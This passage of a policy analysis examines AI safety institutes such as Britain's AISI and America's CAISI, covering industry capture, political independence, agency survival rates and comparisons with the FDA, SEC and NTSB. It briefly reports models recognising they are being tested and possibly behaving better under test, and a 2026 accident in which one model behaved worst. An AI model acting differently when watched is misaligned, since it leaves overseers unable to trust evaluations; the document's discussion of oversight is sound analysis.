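An institute with voluntary access also depends on companies for the models it studies. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reports that critics already saw this as a threat to the institute's impartiality. Even without any threat from a company, staff who hope to test its next model may soften what they write about the current one. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this because they never see the first draft. AISI's trends report combined the results for more than 30 models, so no company received an individual public score. AISI may have done this as a favour to the companies, as a condition of getting the models, or because it was the best way to show a trend.

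However, AISI has published unwelcome details about a company it relies on. Its account of the July 2026 accident named Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the model that behaved worst. Staff who mainly wanted to please Anthropic would have left out the name. But AISI shared the blame for the accident, so the report embarrassed both organizations, and Anthropic could hardly complain that AISI had singled it out.

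Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access to models. It could develop Inspect, its testing software, into an industry standard, and research how to verify what AI developers and agents are doing. A company can't stop that work by refusing to share a model.

They also want AISI to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, in an industry that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. This would create a different dependence, because AISI would be promoting an industry whose quality it also had to judge, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. They would leave the certificates to a separate body, the UK Accreditation Service, which would reduce the conflict. But AISI would still help write the requirements, and British firms would want requirements that suited them.

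### Has industry captured AI policy?

The best-known study of the question is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two colleagues. They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence government. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to no regulation, to weak regulation, or to regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. These were the channels of influence they mentioned most:

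| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it | How it might reach an institute |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Companies persuade it to study distant risks and ignore present ones, or the reverse |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists ask ministers to limit its powers |
| Academic capture | 10 | The outside scientists who review its work have company grants |
| Information management | 9 | A company chooses which test results it sees |
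| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Its staff admire the companies' researchers and want their approval |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies shape how reporters describe its findings |

The examples in the right-hand column are not from the study. Its interviews show what informed people fear but do not measure how often it happens. The seventeen experts follow the same debates, so they may share the same mistakes. Carpenter would ask for more evidence, including proof that policy moved away from the public interest and that a company acted to move it.

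By that standard, there is little evidence of capture at AI institutes. OpenAI's lobbying for a bigger CAISSI budget doesn't fit capture well unless the company expects to control the result. Most of the interference that outsiders can document in 2026 came from governments. The White House reportedly stopped CAISSI's reports and asked companies to withhold models from AISI. Companies may have encouraged some of this in private, but nobody has shown that they did.

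Only nine of the interviews mentioned information management, but it deserves the most attention because it can be harder to detect than lobbying, which leaves traces in meetings and spending records. If a company leaves an experiment out of the material it gives to testers, there may be no trace of the omission, and an honest institute will then publish a reassuring report.

### AISI and the prime minister

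AISI is inside the Cabinet Office, and no law fixes its director's term, its budget or its right to publish. Its leaders have often also worked for prime ministers. Henry de Zoete, its director, used to advise Sunak on AI. Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI until the end of September 2026.

Leung then gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would become the institute's vice-chair and Security Advisor to the government's AI Taskforce, and would also hold a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Her roles overlap less than before, because she no longer runs AISI's technical work while advising the prime minister full time.

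One advantage of having the same person in both jobs is that they can correct a minister who misunderstands the test results. But that person may also know which findings would be awkward for the government, and colleagues may start to anticipate which ones those are. The arrangement would worry outsiders less if AISI published its rules on who can change or delay a report, including whether the vice-chair can.

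The institute's letter of 29 November 2026 is the best evidence so far of how freely it can speak. De Zoete and Nate Burnikell wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, The Straits Times reported. They also warned that AI could outpace people's ability to control it, but wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" about this.

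That caveat counts as evidence of AISI's independence. A letter written only to support a politician's speech would probably have sounded more confident. Burnham read the caveat aloud to the committee along with the warning. The letter also contradicted companies' reassuring claims about their safety methods, even though AISI needs access to their models.

The letter's timing is less convincing evidence of independence. Burnham's office said that he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, so he was probably already preparing his announcement. The listing for de Zoete and Burnikell shows that the Prime Minister's Office put the four-page letter on its own website on 30 November, under Burnham's name. Governments seldom do that with unwelcome advice, so the government was probably glad to have the letter.

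Parliament has found AISI harder to reach. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), as Byrne's committee was then called, asked in July to meet the institute. On 7 September it wrote to de Zoete that nobody had confirmed the request until that week. The government was being reorganized that summer, which may be all that caused the delay. But AISI answers to ministers, whereas a body with its own statute would usually have to answer to Parliament directly.

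Britain already has a model for an adviser with legal protection and no power to punish. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) publishes the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances. A 2011 law gives it complete discretion over how it does that work and requires at least two forecasts a year. The Treasury cannot appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair without the consent of a committee of MPs.

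In September 2022, Liz Truss's government bypassed the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) by announcing large tax cuts without asking it for a forecast. Investors saw the missing forecast as one of several bad signs, and the government's borrowing costs rose sharply. In 2024 Parliament changed the law so that the OBR could publish its own assessment if a government did this again.

A similar law for AISI could set dates for its reports, let it publish without a minister's approval except where a security risk required redactions, and give a committee of MPs a veto over the director's dismissal. Burnham's successor could still ignore the findings but could not easily hide them, because everyone would know when the next report was due.

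## How far do these histories apply to AI?

The FDA, the SEC and the NTSB have all lasted more than fifty years, which is partly why scholars know so much about them. An agency that closes after six years leaves fewer records and interests fewer historians. Someone who reads only about famous agencies can learn how an agency gains power and respect, but not how often agencies fail to do so.

### How long do agencies last?

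In 1976, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973 and found only 27 terminations among 421 agencies. His count missed agencies that were created after 1923 and abolished before 1973, because they appeared on neither list.

Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) instead followed US agencies from their creation. Of the 426 created between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59%, the figure reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article gives 62%. Not all of these agencies vanished, because Lewis also counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, even when some of its staff and work continued.

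His statistical models cover 6,477 agency-years, where one agency operating for one year counts as one agency-year. The average yearly risk of termination was therefore

251 / 6,477 ≈ 0.039, or 3.9%.

If every agency faced that risk every year, the chance of lasting ten years would be

(1 − 0.039)¹⁰ ≈ 0.67.

So about a third of new agencies would not last a decade.

Agencies created by statute did better. Lewis found that they were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action. Statutory agencies made up roughly half of the agency-years, so if their yearly risk is h, the average risk is (h + 2h)/2. Setting that equal to 3.9% gives these rough figures:

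| How the agency began | Yearly risk of ending | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| By statute | 2.6% | 77% |
| By executive action | 5.2% | 59% |

Neither AISI nor CAISI has its own statute, so 59% is the better starting point for both. Obernolte's bill could move CAISI closer to 77%, although a law passed after an agency already exists may protect it less than a law that creates it.

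An agency's risk of being closed also changes with age. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found that the risk starts low, rises and then falls. Earlier work had assumed that it was highest at birth and fell as the agency gained allies. They argue that politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare events, such as scandals and disasters, and wait until they have seen enough because closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse. In support of this, they found that agencies were less likely to close when the budget deficit was large.

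The paper is less clear about when the risk peaks. Its abstract puts the peak at five years and its conclusion at twelve. AISI and CAISI are both about three years old, so on either estimate their risk may not have peaked yet.

Party politics also affects whether agencies survive. Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of termination rose by about 67% if the president was from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. CAISI has been in that position since January 2025. In Britain, James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that ministers tended to close agencies their predecessors had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. AISI has outlasted two changes of prime minister, but it is getting more media attention. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) asked whether the institute was still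 fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

There are good reasons not to take 59% too literally:

- Lewis left out research institutions and purely advisory bodies, which AI safety institutes closely resemble. He also left out offices too small for the government's official manual.
- His data are American and stop in 1997.
- An institute may have unusually strong friends. *Policy networks and the US congressional efforts to terminate* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to abolish. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, and the article attributes this partly to the lively network of supporters around it. The Office of Technology Assessment did not survive. CAISSI has support from OpenAI and from members of both parties.
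- An agency can survive without doing much. CAISSI still exists, but it has stopped publishing its reports.

The British study also found that agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close, and that the agencies that replaced closed ones performed no better. Survival is therefore a poor measure of quality, and the FDA's long life does not prove that its methods are good.

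Famous failures create the opposite bias. Kotz studied the SEC's examinations closely because they had missed Madoff's fraud, and successful examinations don't get that kind of scrutiny. Agency histories are therefore much better evidence of how agencies can fail than of how often they do.

### Where AI differs

Even a fair sample of old agencies would not include one that tested anything quite like an AI model. The table lists seven differences from an agency such as the FDA and the likely effect of each.

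| Difference | Technical credibility | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests are immature | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Few developers | Little change | Mixed | Lower |
| Developers are often abroad | Little change | Lower | Lower |
| Models change within months | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Companies pay far more | Lower | Little change | Mixed |
| Results can be dangerous to publish | Lower | Higher | Lower |
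| Anyone can copy a released model | Lower | Mixed | Higher |

**Immature tests.** Drug reviewers usually know where to look for harm. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, which doctors can measure and trials can detect often enough to estimate its probability. AI testers cannot list everything that might go wrong with a general-purpose model, so they mostly test for dangers somebody has already imagined. Financial regulators had the same problem before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

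Unlike a drug, an AI model may also recognize that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told its testers that it thought they were testing it, and in 2026 Apollo Research warned that this recognition could make a model behave better during the test.

All this makes a reassuring result less convincing and means that access to a finished model reveals less than a drug trial would. It also weakens an institute's defence against politicians, because outside scientists could not settle a dispute over its results as easily as they settled the 1953 dispute over battery powder.

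**Few developers.** Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work better in an industry with few companies, because a regulator can keep track of them all. The largest AI training runs use so much computing power that data centre owners could report them even if the developers did not, so an institute would probably know which developers had not shown it their models. But if one company stopped cooperating, the institute would lose sight of a large part of the field, so each company has more influence over it.

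**Foreign developers.** Foreign drug companies accept the FDA's demands because they want to sell in the United States, and their own governments rarely tell them to withhold data. AISI lost access to new American models in September 2026 after the White House asked developers not to share them with it. CAISI is better placed to get access from American companies, but it lacks the FDA's kind of leverage over Chinese ones.

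European drug regulation is one encouraging precedent. Carpenter and Ezell note that it was once looser than the FDA's and became stricter, so countries did not all lower their standards to match the weakest. But this change took decades, and AI companies could move some of their work abroad much sooner.

**Fast releases.** A ten-month drug review is about 7% as long as the 12 years a company might sell the drug under patent after approval. If a developer replaces its model after four months, a review of the same relative length would take eight or nine days. Developers may replace models even sooner. AISI's November letter, which Byrne's transcript quotes, cited evidence that AI is speeding up the companies' work on new models.

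Short reviews reduce an institute's credibility because testers have to leave things out. They also reduce its independence, since the quickest way to fill the gaps is to rely on the company's own tests.

**Pay.** Every regulator competes with industry for staff, but the pay gap is unusually wide in AI. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses salaries to measure how rare auditors' skills are, and puts a nuclear cybersecurity analyst's pay at $122,000. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. An institute that loses its best testers every two years will struggle to stay credible. The effect on independence is harder to predict, as the research on SEC lawyers showed.

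**Secrecy.** An AI institute has to keep some details of a model's dangerous abilities secret, whereas the NTSB can publish nearly everything it learns about a broken cargo door. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce some of the institute's most important results, and a government that dislikes a finding can credibly cite security as a reason to withhold it. But being able to keep secrets also helps an institute get information. A company may share more with government staff who hold security clearances than with a private auditor, and intelligence agencies certainly will.

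The FDA can get a bad drug off pharmacy shelves, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded copies. Users can also retrain the model or connect it to new tools, so an institute's report may describe a model that behaves quite differently from the one people are using. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the danger can begin even before release. A drug that a company abandons usually does no harm, but a thief could steal an unreleased model and run it.

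Open models do give an institute some freedom, since no developer can punish it for a harsh report by refusing access to them.

The most serious of these differences is probably that the tests are immature. Money and legislation can improve pay considerably and access somewhat, but neither can quickly produce a reliable test for a danger that nobody has thought of. Together, the differences suggest that an institute with the FDA's powers would have a harder time than the FDA has had.

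### What earlier studies concluded

Other researchers have used older regulators as a guide to AI, and they disagreed about where the government should step in. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on 20 expert interviews and a literature review. It compared foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products depend, with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest risk category, which includes pacemakers. It concluded that the models were at least as complex as the devices, more novel, and potentially just as dangerous.

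The report recommended that developers get approval, including outside audits, before putting such a model on the market. It also recommended that regulators get advance notice of large training runs and enough money and staff for the job. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had more than 1,000 staff at the time, and its nuclear regulator about 700, both several times the size of AISI's technical staff.

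*Safe before sale* is weakest in its scope, because it sets aside the political economy of the FDA and international governance, which strongly affect whether an institute stays independent and gets access. A British approval process would work very differently if the White House could ask American companies not to take part.

The AI Now Institute held extended discussions about the FDA with experts, many of whom concluded that AI did not need an FDA, "at least not in that exact form". The institute's report found that the FDA's approach fits finished applications best, because testers can check whether a product works for a particular purpose. For general-purpose models, it described "potentially intractable challenges" in identifying every possible harm in advance and suggested looking to financial regulation instead.

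It also noted that people outside the FDA help control drugs. Doctors can decline to prescribe an approved drug, and insurers can decline to pay for it. AI has few equivalent checks, so a mistake by an AI regulator might go uncorrected for longer.

The group did not seek consensus or a clear set of findings, so its conclusions are hard to weigh. Readers can't tell how many participants held each view or what evidence might have changed their minds.

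For the dangers that AISI studies, the Ada Lovelace Institute seems right to look at the model itself. A model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous before anyone builds a hospital product with it. But AI Now's objection still applies, because the government would have to base its approval on tests that may miss the danger.

Stein and colleagues asked who should do the testing. They examined nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in industries such as aviation, telecommunications, nuclear power, finance and medical software. They rated each regime on how uncertain and severe the risks were, how costly it was to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information was. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where these ratings were high, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors tended to do more where the risks were lower and there were many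 products to check, as with radio devices.

The paper therefore recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could handle most checks of a company's management and security, under public supervision. The paper estimates that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff for this work.

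The study's argument depends on an openly stated assumption that a regime was likely to be effective if the type of auditor suited the conditions in the industry. The study did not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked. But governments may use public inspectors for nuclear plants because of history or politics, and a common arrangement can still be a bad one. The study's agreement with *Safe before sale* is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Merlin Stein co-wrote both.

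Events in 2026 have complicated the advice of Stein and colleagues, who expected public bodies to get access through security clearances and legal mandates. AISI has no legal mandate, and Anthropic gave METR, a private evaluator, deeper access than it gave AISI. The case for public testing is still good, but it depends on a right of access that Parliament has not created.

Carpenter and Ezell were the most cautious about approval. They listed the conditions that let the FDA approve drugs and checked whether advanced AI met them. They judged the greatest obstacles to be the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. They did not think these obstacles were permanent. The FDA's own powers grew over decades alongside pharmacology and statistics, and lighter rules, such as a duty to report incidents, could help an AI regulator learn in the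 same way.

Carpenter and Ezell mostly use the modern FDA for comparison, however. The agency began reviewing drugs for safety in 1938, well before today's system of clinical trials existed, so a regulator may not need mature science to start. They also acknowledge the main problem with learning gradually, which is that a society might not recover from the worst accidents.

### Which cases are closest?

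The table scores seven cases from 0 to 2 on five features that AI safety institutes have or may soon have. The scores are judgments, and a reader can change them.

| Case | Began without power to punish | Looks for danger before harm | Companies hold the evidence | Methods unsettled | Powers or status changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Chemistry | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| FDA drug approval | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
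| NIOSH | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| NTSB | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Bank supervisors | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| SEC examiners | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bureau of Standards, 1953 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The Bureau of Chemistry ranks first because it was a laboratory with disputed methods that Congress turned into an enforcer, and its research suffered. The best objection to this ranking is that AISI cannot buy an unreleased model the way Wiley could buy ketchup in a shop. A reader who thinks this difference matters most could triple the weight of the evidence column, which would put the FDA ahead by 11 points to 10.

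NIOSH scores well, but it has never had regulatory powers, so its history can't show how an agency changes when it gains them. That hardly matters for an institute that is going to remain a research body. Without the last column, NIOSH ties with the Bureau of Chemistry at 6.

A case with a low total can still be useful. The Bureau of Standards ranks last because it was testing a powder that anyone could buy, but it is the best example here of scientists surviving a minister's anger. Bank supervisors rank in the middle, but they show that an agency can have the power to punish the firms it inspects without losing access to them.

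The EU's AI Office is more relevant here than any of these agencies, but its enforcement powers are too new to judge. If it uses them, a few years of its record could be better evidence than all seven histories.
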